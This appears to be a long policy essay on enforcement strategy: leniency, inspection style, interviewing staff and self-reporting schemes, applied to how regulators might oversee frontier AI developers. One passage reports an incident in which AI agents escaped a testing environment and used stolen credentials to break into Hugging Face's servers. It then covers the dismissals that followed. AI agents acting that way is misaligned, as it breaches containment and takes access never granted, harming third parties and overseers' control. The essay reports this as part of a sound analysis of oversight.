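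The programme produced $322.19 in tax assessments, the amounts officials calculated businesses owed, for each dollar it spent, compared with $5.21 for enforcement by deterrence alone. Christian also estimated that the programme's indirect effects were more than twice as large as its direct ones, which fits the finding from the paper mills that much of the benefit of enforcement occurs outside the firm the regulator deals with.

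A sixtyfold difference is too large to credit to forgiveness alone. The programme combined deferred punishment with careful targeting and a lot of contact, so businesses may have responded mainly to the attention. Officials also didn't assign businesses to the programme at random. Assessments are the amounts businesses were billed, so a high total doesn't show that they paid or that they reported honestly in later years.

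Florida officials also had information that an AI regulator may lack. They had identified the evaders, could work out what each one owed, and could see from later tax returns whether the business had started paying. Deferring punishment is much safer under those conditions than when the regulator can't measure a developer's progress.

### The record of responsive regulation in 24 cases

Florida is one of 24 cases in a review by the regulation scholar Jeroen van der Heijden, which he summarises in Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)*. He began with more than 1,000 journal articles that cite Ayres and Braithwaite's book and found 30 that directly assessed how their approach performed. Those 30 articles covered 24 cases because some examined the same one.

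Responsive regulation did better than the alternatives in eight cases and worse in six. In the remaining ten, it made no clear difference, or the result depended on how officials applied it, how firms experienced it or what other reforms were under way. The gains ranged from large, as in Florida's tax revenue and Chinese firms' energy savings, to modest, as in garment manufacturers' compliance with human rights standards.

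An eight-to-six split is very weak evidence of an advantage. If responsive regulation were equally likely to do better or worse than the alternative in each of those 14 cases, it would do better in at least eight about 40% of the time. The tally also gives an impression of success the same weight as a large, measured gain, and half of the successes had no figures. Most of the studies took place within five years of the change, which may have been too soon to judge it. Some cases also compared responsive regulation with strict enforcement, while others compared it with leaving the market alone.

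Van der Heijden's conditions for success, drawn from the same 30 articles and another 35 with indirect evidence, are more useful than the score. Officials need training and written guidance, because an approach that lets them decide when to escalate can easily become inconsistent or favour particular firms. Firms need to know how the process works, because they may otherwise mistake a routine escalation for bullying, and they tend to think a regulator is harsher than it intends to be.

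The approach also works better when the regulator and the firm deal with each other repeatedly and the firm cares about the long term. Firms must expect the regulator to escalate when it says it will, and a reputation for softness is likely to weaken compliance across the industry. Although the pyramid starts with persuasion, an early fine sometimes helps show that the regulator is serious. Where the rule of law is weak, firms may think they can manipulate a friendly regulator, so the regulator may need to act severely from the start.

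Van der Heijden found that the approach can go wrong in several ways. Officials may pursue easy cases instead of difficult ones. Firms may adopt the required procedures on paper without using them. Outsiders who report violations may flood the agency with visible but trivial ones, leaving it less time for serious risks that are hard to see. An AI regulator would face all three problems. Anyone can easily spot and prove that a safety framework is missing a heading, but it is harder to detect and prove that a test for dangerous abilities was poorly run.

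### What separates the successes from the failures

Lenient schemes that worked usually involved someone checking whether the firm had fixed the problem. Florida deferred punishment only as long as a business cooperated. A regulator can also reinspect, order corrections and consult with managers without fining anyone. In a review of workplace safety, Mischke and colleagues found that follow-up inspections produced better compliance than the average inspection of other types. Schubert and colleagues report that inspections ending in an order to correct something did more to improve risk management and reduce injuries than inspections without one. Two of the studies they reviewed also found that employers were more likely to adopt safety measures when managers had a consultation after the inspection.

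A firm also needs to believe that something worse will follow if it does nothing. Formal notices to paper mills had no visible effect where past enforcement gave the mills little reason to expect a fine. The threatening letter to contractors worked without new inspections, but only over four months and among small firms that couldn't easily find out that the threat was empty. Schubert and colleagues found that high penalties improved compliance with safety rules and low ones did not, which suggests that following a warning with a small fine can also fail. But in one American study they cite, more inspections and consultations were associated with fewer deaths at work, while higher average penalties were not.

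The last ingredient is a record of past breaches that affects how the regulator treats the next one. The air pollution simulation suggests that such a record is valuable. In another study from Schubert and colleagues' review, regulators didn't share their records, and companies caught breaking rules in one American state later committed fewer violations there but more in other states, apparently because they had learned only which regulator was watching.

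No study has varied these three features separately, so nobody knows how much each contributes. Schemes with good follow-up may also have better staff or more money. But the pattern helps explain why studies of leniency reach such different results. Two regulators can send identical warning letters and still have different policies if only one of them follows up on the warning, backs it with a serious penalty and remembers it.

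For AI developers, the record may be the easiest of the three to create, because there are so few companies to track. But California, New York, Illinois and the European Commission will each see a different part of a developer's conduct, so a late notice that is the developer's fourth lapse might look like the first to each of them. Following up is harder, because a regulator can confirm that a missing report has arrived much more easily than it can confirm that a developer now tests its models properly. The next step is weakest where the law allows only a small fine, because a developer that ignores a warning has little more to fear than one that heeds it.

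## How inspectors' manner and interviews affect compliance and candour

Enforcement records show which firms received a warning but not how the inspector delivered it, so researchers study inspectors' manner mainly by questioning inspectors and the people they inspect. A manager may be eager to fix a breach if the inspector explains why it matters, but only resentful if the inspector treats them as a crook. An inspector's manner may also affect how much the regulator learns, because people decide how much to reveal while talking to the inspector.

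### 410 nursing homes

The most detailed research of this kind took place in Australia. In 1987 the federal government moved to take over nursing-home inspection from the states and introduced 31 standards covering residents' health care, privacy, safety and daily lives. John Braithwaite, who co-wrote *Responsive Regulation*, and his colleague Toni Makkai led a study of 410 homes around the country's four largest cities.

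*Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) reports that at least two inspectors, one of them a nurse, visited each nursing home for an average of 6.5 hours and rated each standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. The researchers then interviewed the home's director of nursing, sometimes for three hours or more. They also sent questionnaires to 258 inspectors, and 74% returned usable answers. Inspectors went back to 341 of the homes, mostly after 18 to 20 months, so the researchers could see whether each home's score out of 31 had risen or fallen. When independent inspectors rated the same 50 homes, their scores had a correlation of at least 0.93 (1 is a perfect match), which is unusually reliable for this kind of research.

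The researchers were testing Braithwaite's theory of reintegrative shaming. *Reintegrative Shaming, Shame, and Criminal Justice* (Harris, 2006) describes this as disapproval that respects the person, doesn't label them as bad and ends in forgiveness. Stigmatizing disapproval is disrespectful and leaves the label in place. Suppose an inspector finds a resident in untreated pain. A reintegrative inspector would tell the director that this is a serious failure, that the director can put it right, and that the matter will be closed once the resident's care improves. A stigmatizing inspector would treat the director as a negligent person who needs watching. A tolerant inspector would sympathise and say that every home has bad days.

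Makkai and Braithwaite's *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994) reports that nursing homes' compliance improved significantly after visits from inspection teams that believed in respectful disapproval. Compliance fell by about the same amount after visits from teams with stigmatizing attitudes. For homes visited by teams with tolerant attitudes, the change was in between.

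This result counts against both harshness and indulgence. It doesn't show whether penalties work, because respectful and tolerant teams could both let a home off without one. The two kinds of team differed in whether they thought inspectors should make clear that the breach was wrong. The most successful attitude included forgiveness, but only after disapproval.

Respectful disapproval helped where the home and the inspection team had some tie to each other, and made no difference otherwise. A regulator that deals with an AI developer through formal letters to its legal department will probably gain little from writing them respectfully. It might do better to assign the same few officials to each developer for several years, although officials who grow close to a company may become reluctant to criticise it.

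Harris wrote that the nursing-home result was probably the strongest support for the theory at that time, but other tests gave mixed results. In a telephone survey, adults who had experienced more stigmatizing disapproval thought themselves more likely to offend, but those who had experienced more reintegrative disapproval did not think themselves less likely to. In Harris's own study, researchers randomly assigned 900 Australian drink-drivers to an ordinary court case or the offer of a conference designed to encourage respectful disapproval. The 720 drivers who were interviewed saw the conferences as more reintegrative than court but not as less stigmatizing, so officials who try to avoid stigmatizing people may still do so.

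### Being heard, being trusted and expecting to be caught

Makkai and Braithwaite asked the directors about six aspects of fair treatment, including whether inspectors were unbiased, treated homes consistently and respected their rights. Only one, which the researchers called control, predicted better compliance. Directors scored high on control if they felt that inspectors had let them give their side, considered it and let it influence the ratings. Whether directors found the team courteous or rude did not predict compliance.

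*Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1994) links improved compliance in nursing homes to inspections in which managers felt that inspectors trusted them. But inspectors were more likely to distrust homes that really were untrustworthy and at risk of slipping into poor care, so some of the homes they trusted may have been the ones most likely to improve anyway. Braithwaite and Makkai took the finding as support for starting with dialogue and trust, then moving to punishment if a firm abuses them.

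The researchers also tested a version of Becker's model that separates the chance of being caught from the chance of being punished. If D is the director's estimate of the chance that inspectors will detect a breach, P the chance that a particular sanction will follow and S how much that sanction would hurt, the expected cost of a breach is the sum of

D × P × S

over all the available sanctions. There were five of these, ranging from a $2,000 fine to the loss of all federal funding or of the home's licence. If a director thought detection 80% likely and the fine 10% likely after that, the fine would add only $160 to the expected cost, far less than the wages of an extra nurse.

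*Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, by Braithwaite and Makkai, found some evidence that homes complied better when their directors expected inspectors to detect breaches, but no such evidence for the likelihood or severity of sanctions. *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994), which followed the homes over time, again found partial support for the effect of detection.

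If expected penalties made no difference, directors presumably disliked being caught for other reasons. After a bad rating, inspectors went through the home's failures with its staff in a meeting, and many directors may have cared about their standing as nurses. The American paper mills, by contrast, did not detectably respond to formal notices without fines. An AI developer's safety researchers may resemble the nurses more than its finance department does, so a regulator has a reason to present its findings to the people who did the work as well as to the company's lawyers.

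Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, hypothesizes that tit-for-tat enforcement is most likely to work when people think the law is morally right, the legislator has the authority to make it, and the people it blames deserve blame. A safety researcher may well feel guilty about a skipped test for biological weapons risks but not about a missing heading. If so, an inspector who expresses the same disapproval of both will lose credibility.

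### How firms perceive a regulator's style

Firms respond to inspectors' treatment as they perceive it. Peter Mascini and Eelco van Wijk (2009) studied the Dutch food safety authority and found that food companies thought inspectors were harsher than the inspectors meant to be. A firm may therefore read a letter as a threat when the official meant it as a friendly reminder. The regulator can reduce this risk by stating in the letter what will happen if the firm corrects the breach and if it doesn't.

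Peter May and Robert Wood (2003) studied building inspectors and homebuilders in Washington State. They found that inspectors' style affected compliance only indirectly, through what builders knew about the code and how much they cooperated. Improving knowledge of the rules is less promising for frontier developers, whose lawyers already know them.

Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, asked Australian businesses how an enforcement agency had reacted to them throughout an investigation and how they had reacted in turn. They found little evidence that the agency practised tit for tat. Where it did, they found slight evidence that firms behaved better but none that their attitudes changed. A more conciliatory style, modelled on restorative justice, had clearer effects on attitudes but none on behaviour. A regulator that judged its approach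 by how satisfied firms were could therefore believe it was succeeding when compliance had not changed. Similarly, in the nursing-home study, directors' views of how fairly inspectors had treated them were more closely related to their satisfaction than to compliance.

### What these surveys can't establish

The nursing-home researchers measured what inspectors believed about enforcement, but inspectors may not have acted on those beliefs. The researchers also didn't assign inspection teams to homes at random. If harsher teams tended to visit homes that were already getting worse, the later drop in compliance would look like an effect of their harshness.

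The finding on control is weaker because directors answered those questions after the second inspection, when some already knew that their home had improved. The good news may have made them remember the inspectors as better listeners. A persuasive director might also have talked the second team into higher ratings. That director would report having influence, and the home would appear to improve, even if residents' care had stayed the same. The finding could also be due to chance. If six unrelated measures each had a 5% chance of appearing significant by accident, at least one would do so about 26% of the time.

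Reliable ratings can still be wrong if all inspectors overlook the same thing. Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007) note in *Regulating Aged Care* that inspectors rated 94% of the homes as meeting the standard on freedom from pain, but the researchers, who watched inspections, believed that residents were suffering needlessly. Australian inspectors paid less attention than American ones to asking residents about pain, observing treatments and checking the records. AI regulators face the same danger with safety tests. If every official accepts a developer's summary of a test, they will all agree that the developer complied, even if it did not.

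### An inspection interview, step by step

Braithwaite and colleagues describe a 2005 inspection that shows how an interview can uncover more than a document check. On a short follow-up visit to an Australian nursing home, an inspector noticed an old dressing, curling at the edges, on a resident's wound. The resident said no nurse had checked the wound since the dressing was put on. Without mentioning this, the inspector asked the nurse in charge how she found out about wounds and how she made sure staff were treating them. The nurse said she tracked wounds through the incident report. This wound wasn't in the report, and she didn't know about it.

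The inspector then looked for other cases. Only one other resident had a wound, and staff had recorded it in the incident report but not in the care plan. Two cases seemed too few to prove a pattern, so the inspector asked about residents who had recently died and found another whose records had the same gap. By now the inspector expected a dispute and began noting precisely what had happened to each resident and where staff had recorded it. The nurse protested that the care was good and only the paperwork was faulty.

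It was important that the inspector began by questioning the person who had direct experience of the care, rather than the person responsible for describing it. An AI regulator checking whether a developer had tested the final version of a model should speak to the engineers who ran the test as well as the head of policy. It should pick the engineers itself from test logs or organisation charts, because a company will pick confident and well-prepared witnesses.

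The regulator also has to decide who else may attend the interview. An engineer whose manager is listening may hesitate to say that the manager cut the testing short. A company lawyer can correct misunderstandings and protect trade secrets, but works for the company, whose interests may differ from the engineer's, so the engineer may need a separate lawyer. Lawyers can also make officials reluctant to act firmly. In one American nursing home with rodent droppings and serious failures in almost every area of care, Braithwaite and colleagues saw inspectors respond weakly because another home's lawyer had recently given them a hard time and they didn't want to go through it again.

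The questions should begin broadly, as the inspector's did. If she had opened by saying that she had found a neglected wound, the nurse could have explained that one case and might never have described the system that missed it. An AI official could first ask an engineer how the team decides which version of a model to test, then ask which version the team tested in March, and finally show the engineer a log that seems to contradict the answer. This order lets the official compare an unprompted account with the records and gives an honest engineer the chance to explain a discrepancy.

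Checking documents also protects people from false accusations, since a log can confirm an engineer's account as well as contradict it. But firms can produce documents just to satisfy inspectors. After regulators required the American home to write goals into its residents' care plans, staff added easy ones, such as having a resident smoke in his or her room only three days a week. An interviewer can expose this by asking who uses the document and what they last changed because of it.

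In the inspections that Makkai and Braithwaite studied, the team then met the home's staff to discuss its initial ratings. Staff could dispute the ratings and discuss a plan for fixing the problems, and the team sometimes came back to collect more information. Braithwaite has compared such a closing meeting to a restorative justice conference, according to IIRP, an institute that promotes restorative practices. The closing meeting is the obvious place to give a firm the hearing that seemed to improve compliance. A regulator needs to let new evidence change its findings without letting a persistent firm bargain them down, so it should record its initial ratings and its reason for any change.

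The written follow-up came within ten days, and the home then had six weeks to object. A report on an AI developer should state what officials found, what the developer agreed to do and when officials will check. It should not reveal which employee supplied which information.

### Rapport and accusation

Much of the evidence on how to question people comes from research on criminal suspects. An accusatory interviewer assumes that the suspect is guilty, cuts off denials and tries to get a confession. An information-gathering interviewer builds rapport, asks open questions and compares the answers with the evidence. In a 2014 review, Christian Meissner and colleagues combined five field studies and 12 experiments on the two approaches. In the experiments, accusatory questioning produced more true confessions than simply asking, but also more false ones. Information-gathering produced at least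 as many true confessions as accusation, with fewer false ones. The researchers couldn't make this comparison in the field studies because they didn't know who was guilty.

Most employees a safety regulator interviews will be witnesses, and they have less reason to lie than suspects do. They also have less reason to put up with an accusation, because they can usually end the conversation or refer the official to a lawyer. Building rapport with AI staff therefore looks like a better approach than accusing them, although nobody has tested it on them.

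Braithwaite has recommended that regulators also borrow from motivational interviewing, which psychologists developed to treat problem drinkers. The counsellor avoids arguing and asks questions that lead drinkers to state their own reasons for change. A regulator might ask a developer's head of safety what the company's framework is meant to prevent, how confident the team is that last quarter's tests achieved this, and what would increase that confidence. Someone who has just described how the company falls short of a promise may be more willing to fix the problem. But drinking usually harms the drinker, whereas an AI company may profit from testing too little. Motivational interviewing can't remove that incentive, so it is better suited to staff who already want to comply than to executives who have decided that compliance costs too much.

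### When a promise of leniency distorts the answer

A promise of leniency can make people talk by reducing what they stand to lose. In some workplaces, people are afraid to record even harmless information. Braithwaite and colleagues describe a Sydney nursing home where many residents were falling in 2004. Staff often helped them up without recording the fall, and those from formerly communist countries feared that a record would lead to blame. A committee used the limited data to identify unsafe footwear as one cause. The home told families what makes a shoe safe and encouraged them to give suitable pairs for Father's Day. Because nobody was blamed, staff became more confident about recording falls, and the home could look for other causes.

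Nobody in that home had to confess to anything in order to get better treatment. When leniency depends on a confession, some innocent people will give one. Melissa Russano and colleagues (2005) measured this in *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*. They asked students to solve some problems alone and others with a partner, who was secretly working for the researchers. With half of the students, the partner asked for help on a problem they were supposed to solve alone, which tempted them to cheat. An interviewer then accused every student of cheating and asked for a signed confession. Some interviewers offered a deal with milder consequences, some played down the offence with sympathetic excuses, and some did both. The final column below shows what share of the confessions would be true if one in five of the people questioned were guilty:

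| Interviewer's tactic | Guilty students who confessed | Innocent students who confessed | Confessions that would be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46% | 6% | 66% |
| Deal | 72% | 14% | 56% |
| Sympathetic excuses | 81% | 18% | 53% |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 34% |

The deal produced many more true confessions, but it more than doubled the false ones. The sympathetic excuses also show why interviewers should not confuse rapport with playing down the breach. An interviewer can listen respectfully without suggesting that the answer doesn't matter.

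AI employees would have more at stake than these students, and probably legal advice, so the percentages may not carry over. But an engineer who expects immunity for helping officials prove their theory would still have a reason to agree with it, or to blame a colleague who has left. A regulator can weaken this incentive by promising leniency for a complete and accurate account, whether or not it supports a case. It should also avoid revealing what it expects to hear, and ask for details it can check, such as the name of a log file or the date of a meeting, which an engineer who wasn't involved would find hard to get right.

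A promise not to punish employees for candid answers must come from someone who can keep it. A regulator can decline to penalise an employee, but it can't guarantee that the employee's manager will forgive an embarrassing answer. Reduced penalties for companies that disclose breaches don't remove this risk for the employee, because the reduction goes to the company.

### Who can question AI company staff

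The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission no express power to summon or interview a developer's employees. Lawyers may answer the Commission's requests for information on the developer's behalf, although the developer remains responsible if the answers are incomplete or misleading. Before making a formal demand, the Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, which can cover internal testing and safeguards. Officials could use this dialogue to meet engineers, but the Act doesn't let them choose which ones attend.

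Under EU competition law and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, the European Commission can interview anyone who consents. Adding a similar power to the AI Act would let officials approach an engineer directly instead of going through the company, though the engineer could still refuse to talk.

California's SB 53 doesn't provide for routine interviews with staff either, but the state's Attorney General has a general power to subpoena witnesses in an investigation and question them under oath. New York's has a similar power. These powers are stronger than the Commission's but less suited to ordinary conversation. A company will assume from a subpoena that it is under suspicion, and most people who receive one will bring a lawyer and say as little as they can. Subpoenas are useful for establishing who knew about a concealed incident, but they are a poor way to find out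 that a testing team has too little time.

Regular interviews would fill this gap. A regulator could speak privately every quarter to ten people at each frontier developer, chosen partly by role and partly at random. With six developers, that makes 60 interviews a quarter, which two full-time interviewers could nearly cover if each interview took two working days to prepare, conduct and write up. The routine would also protect the people who speak. If officials interviewed one engineer and acted against the company a week later, the company could easily guess the source, but guessing would be much harder if they had interviewed ten people. If interviewers asked the same questions at every company, they could also notice when one developer's staff were unusually worried or gave unusually uniform answers.

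Such interviews would have limits. Employees who own shares in their company may lose money if its breaches become public, and the company could coach its staff. The regulator would also need interviewers who understood the technical answers. Above all, employees would need to believe they could speak frankly to an outsider without losing their jobs.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

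A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 tested that belief. In July the company had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

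OpenAI said that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but it didn't disclose the details. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

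The researchers give a different account. Korbak said that OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that the reason for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, which he described as part of his job. In their letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They also deny leaking information about OpenAI's models to the press.

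Wang could read an executive's email because OpenAI had given her access for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it did not, and she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. If that is a full account, OpenAI dismissed her for a minor violation that she had reported at once, and her former colleagues have learned that prompt disclosure may not protect them. But if OpenAI is right about a pattern of violations, the email may have been one breach among several, and staff have less reason to fear reporting a single mistake.

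NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI repeatedly denied the allegations and said it had not abandoned its safety commitment. Outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. An AI company has legitimate reasons to punish careless handling of information, since a leak could expose security weaknesses or a customer's data.

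The effect on candour doesn't depend entirely on who is right. Korbak and colleagues say that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak and no longer know what is allowed. This is the researchers' impression, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI staff that would confirm it. But an employee who can't tell which conversations with an outside investigator are allowed has a strong reason to avoid all of them. The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A regulator could go further and require every developer to publish such rules and guarantee that answering an authorised investigator's questions is not misconduct.

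Existing legal protection covers only part of this problem. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain safety staff who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and some people inside the company, but not reports to a private evaluator such as METR. It also wouldn't clearly protect an engineer who told an official only that last month's tests had felt rushed, even though such remarks may be the earliest warning a regulator can get.

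## What happens when firms may report their own breaches for a lighter penalty

Officials can uncover a breach through interviews only if they know whom to ask. Many regulators therefore also have a standing offer of lighter penalties for firms that report their own breaches before an inspector finds them.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* how a regulator can offer a lighter penalty for self-reporting without weakening deterrence. Suppose a regulator investigates one firm in five and fines each violator it finds $1 million, so a violator expects to pay $200,000 on average. The regulator then offers to accept slightly less than $200,000 from any firm that reports itself. Every violator takes the offer. Breaking the rule still costs a firm about $200,000, so firms have no new reason to do it.

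The regulator collects about $80 million either way, but it now has to investigate only 120 firms, one in five of the 600 that stayed silent, instead of 200. Firms that dislike risk also gain, because they swap a one in five chance of losing $1 million for a smaller, certain payment. The regulator also learns of 400 breaches instead of 80. The economist Robert Innes pointed out in 1999 that this lets violators repair the damage sooner, which matters more for safety than the saving on inspections.

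The regulator can't stop investigating the silent firms, even though none of them has anything to hide in this example. If it did, the next violator would have no reason to report. Write p for the chance of detection without a report, F for the full fine, r for the reduced penalty and c for the other costs of reporting, such as bad publicity and extra inspections. A firm reports if

r + c ≤ p × F.

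With a full fine of $1 million, the offer has to shrink quickly as detection becomes less likely:

| Chance of detection without a report | Highest penalty a firm would accept for reporting | The same, if reporting also costs it $50,000 in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| 5% | $50,000 | $0 |
| 1% | $10,000 | None; the firm stays silent even if the regulator waives the whole penalty |

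Firms will report a breach only if the reduced penalty is no higher than the penalty they would expect if they stayed silent. When the chance of detection is close to zero, that expected penalty is trivial, so a reduced penalty low enough to get firms to report deters nobody. Self-reporting doesn't cause this weakness, but it can't fix it either.

Most real schemes go further than Kaplow and Shavell's and impose no penalty on firms that report. On its own, that would give firms a reason to break a rule on purpose, keep the savings and report afterwards. To prevent this, regulators usually require that the breach was unintentional, that the firm reported it promptly rather than waiting until an inspection was imminent, that the firm corrected it, and that it isn't a repeat.

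### Three reporting schemes in American aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting programme in April 1975. It soon handed the reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA removes identifying details from each report and returns the slip with the reporter's name as a receipt. NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached, but the FAA may not use any other reports for enforcement.

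Suppose a pilot strays into the wrong airspace by mistake and files a report with NASA. If a controller noticed the error and the FAA opens a case, the pilot can show the receipt for the report and avoid a fine or suspension. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke the rules, which would rule out another waiver for five years. The receipt is valuable because the controller may have seen the error. A pilot who was sure nobody had noticed would gain no legal protection from filing, although many might still report for the sake of safety.

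Airlines run a second scheme for their own employees. FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) describes a committee of a manager, a union representative and an FAA inspector that decides by consensus whether to accept each report and what training or other correction should follow. If they can't agree about an apparent violation, the inspector decides.

The third scheme covers violations by the airlines themselves. The US Department of Transportation inspector general's audit *Further Actions Are Needed to Improve FAA's Oversight of the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2014) reported that 98% of carriers in the category that includes the major airlines participated.

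| | NASA reports | Employees' reports to airlines | Airlines' own disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | Required | Required; reckless conduct also disqualifies | Required |
| Prompt | Within 10 days | The committee weighs any delay, unless the report is the only source | Immediately, and before the FAA learns of the breach |
| Corrected | No condition | The employee must complete any correction | The airline must stop the breach at once, plan a lasting fix and audit it |
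| Not repeated | No violation found by the FAA in the past five years | The committee may reject a repeat with the same cause | No separate condition |
| Benefit | No fine or suspension | No FAA action | No civil penalty |
| If a condition fails | Ordinary enforcement, without using the report | The FAA may open its own investigation | The airline loses its protection from a civil penalty |

The employees' scheme also limits how the FAA can use a rejected report. If the committee decides that a mechanic was reckless, the FAA can start an investigation from basic facts such as the date, the flight number and the apparent violation, but it can't use the mechanic's written account as evidence. It can use the whole report only if the case involves crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. Without this rule, employees who weren't sure whether their mistake counted as reckless would be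 safer saying nothing.

### When officials stop checking the conditions

In March 2007, Southwest Airlines discovered that it had missed mandatory crack inspections on 46 aircraft. DOT OIG found that the FAA's principal maintenance inspector encouraged the airline to disclose the violation formally, which would let it avoid any penalty, and the FAA accepted the disclosure. The disclosure scheme requires an airline to stop a violation at once, but Southwest kept flying the aircraft for several days. By April, according to DOT OIG, the FAA's own reviews had found the inspector complicit. The FAA did not propose a fine until 2008, after whistleblowers among its inspectors had gone to Congress. It proposed $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million.

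The FAA then required senior managers to approve each disclosure, but the 2014 audit found that its staff often couldn't tell whether airlines had met the conditions. In a sample of 110 disclosures, 77 had no details of a follow-up inspection. Three of the ten airlines visited hadn't done the required audits of their own repairs. One airline had disclosed a missed battery inspection and promised to upgrade its tracking system. The upgrade stalled, and the airline missed another inspection. Even after the airline disclosed the second miss, the FAA's inspectors didn't know that the upgrade was unfinished.

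Repeat breaches were just as hard to spot. At eight of the ten FAA offices, inspectors relied on memory to recognise them, and at one office the chief operations inspector changed six times in three years. A new inspector at a major airline accepted three disclosures of flights with too few flight attendants before realising that the FAA had already accepted nine others. An airline whose repeat breaches go unnoticed can keep reporting them without paying a penalty, which removes much of the financial reason to prevent them.

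The employees' scheme has failed through both too much leniency and too little trust. DOT OIG's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009) describes a January 2006 accident in El Paso, in which a mechanic died while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. The pilots filed a report within a day, and the committee accepted it. The committee's FAA member had previously flown for the same airline. The inspector general objected that the authorities investigate every accident, so the FAA had given leniency in return for information it would have received anyway.

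Pilots at four airlines, including American and Delta, temporarily left their reporting programmes in disputes over how the airlines had treated colleagues who filed reports. Many pilots regarded even extra simulator training as punishment. These disputes show why a regulator's promise of leniency means little to employees unless it also binds their employer.

### The FAA's move away from penalties in 2015

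In 2015 the FAA extended lenient treatment to unintentional breaches that its own inspectors discover. Under its Compliance Program, inspectors respond with counselling, training or changes to procedures if the violator is willing and able to comply. They must refer a case for legal enforcement if the conduct was intentional or reckless or created an unacceptable risk, or if the violator didn't complete the correction. They may also refer repeated violations.

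The FAA's largest inspection office closed 4,998 enforcement actions in 2012 but only 881 in 2019, according to *Aviation Safety* (2020), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Across the agency, most of the decline was in warning letters and similar administrative actions, which fell from over 6,000 a year to under 2,000. Fines, suspensions and other legal actions fell only slightly. The FAA therefore mainly replaced formal warnings with coaching, rather than dropping fines.

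Most of the people GAO interviewed liked the new approach. Officials in five of seven FAA field offices thought compliance had improved, and eight of 13 industry associations and other organisations thought both compliance and openness had improved. In one case, an airline reported that its mechanics had installed many incorrect parts. An FAA team traced some of the errors to an overcomplicated parts catalogue, and the airline has since reported fewer of them. The threat of a fine might have led the airline to hide the problem. But companies that expect fewer penalties have a reason to praise the policy, and the fall in reported errors could also mean that mechanics are reporting a smaller share of them.

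Nobody had measured the programme's overall effect. In 2004, GAO recommended that the FAA find out whether its enforcement and partnership programmes worked. Sixteen years later, the FAA still had no agency-wide evaluation, and one of its offices had no plans for one because nobody had told it to. The FAA pointed to a continuing fall in fatal accidents but acknowledged that the programme wasn't the only cause.

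In May 2025 the FAA showed that it had carried out annual internal assessments over the previous four years, and GAO closed its recommendation. The FAA assesses, among other things, whether violators correct the breaches it discovers. This is useful to know, but it can't show whether the same companies would have committed fewer breaches under the old policy.

Individual audits have been less encouraging. One airline's maintenance contractor failed to complete required inspections for 20 months despite repeated compliance actions, and the FAA never took enforcement action. In 2025, DOT OIG reported that the FAA had left problems with SkyWest's maintenance unresolved for more than four years and that its inspectors didn't always identify recurring violations. AIN (2026), an aviation news service, quotes the inspector general's finding that inspectors "miss opportunities to address root causes"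 when they don't consistently analyse past data. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources 'Insufficient' to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026) reports that the FAA also has too few inspectors and too small a travel budget to oversee United's maintenance properly. Using coaching instead of enforcement still takes staff and money if inspectors have to keep checking that it worked.

### Which polluters disclose, and whether they improve

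Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered lighter penalties under its audit policy to firms that report their own violations. Under the 2000 version, a firm must disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it, normally correct it within 60 days and take steps to prevent another. The firm must have found the violation through its own efforts, not through monitoring the law already required, and before a regulator or private plaintiff would probably have found it. A firm doesn't qualify if it had a similar violation at the same site in the previous three years or if the violation caused serious actual harm. The policy doesn't separately require the violation to be unintentional, but it doesn't protect managers who knowingly took part in a crime.

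A firm that meets every condition pays none of the part of the penalty that reflects how serious the violation was. If it found the violation by chance instead of through a regular audit or compliance system, that part is cut by 75%. If it fails any other condition, it loses the policy's protection. In every case the EPA can still recover the money the firm saved by breaking the rule, so a firm has less to gain by violating first and confessing later than it does under the aviation schemes.

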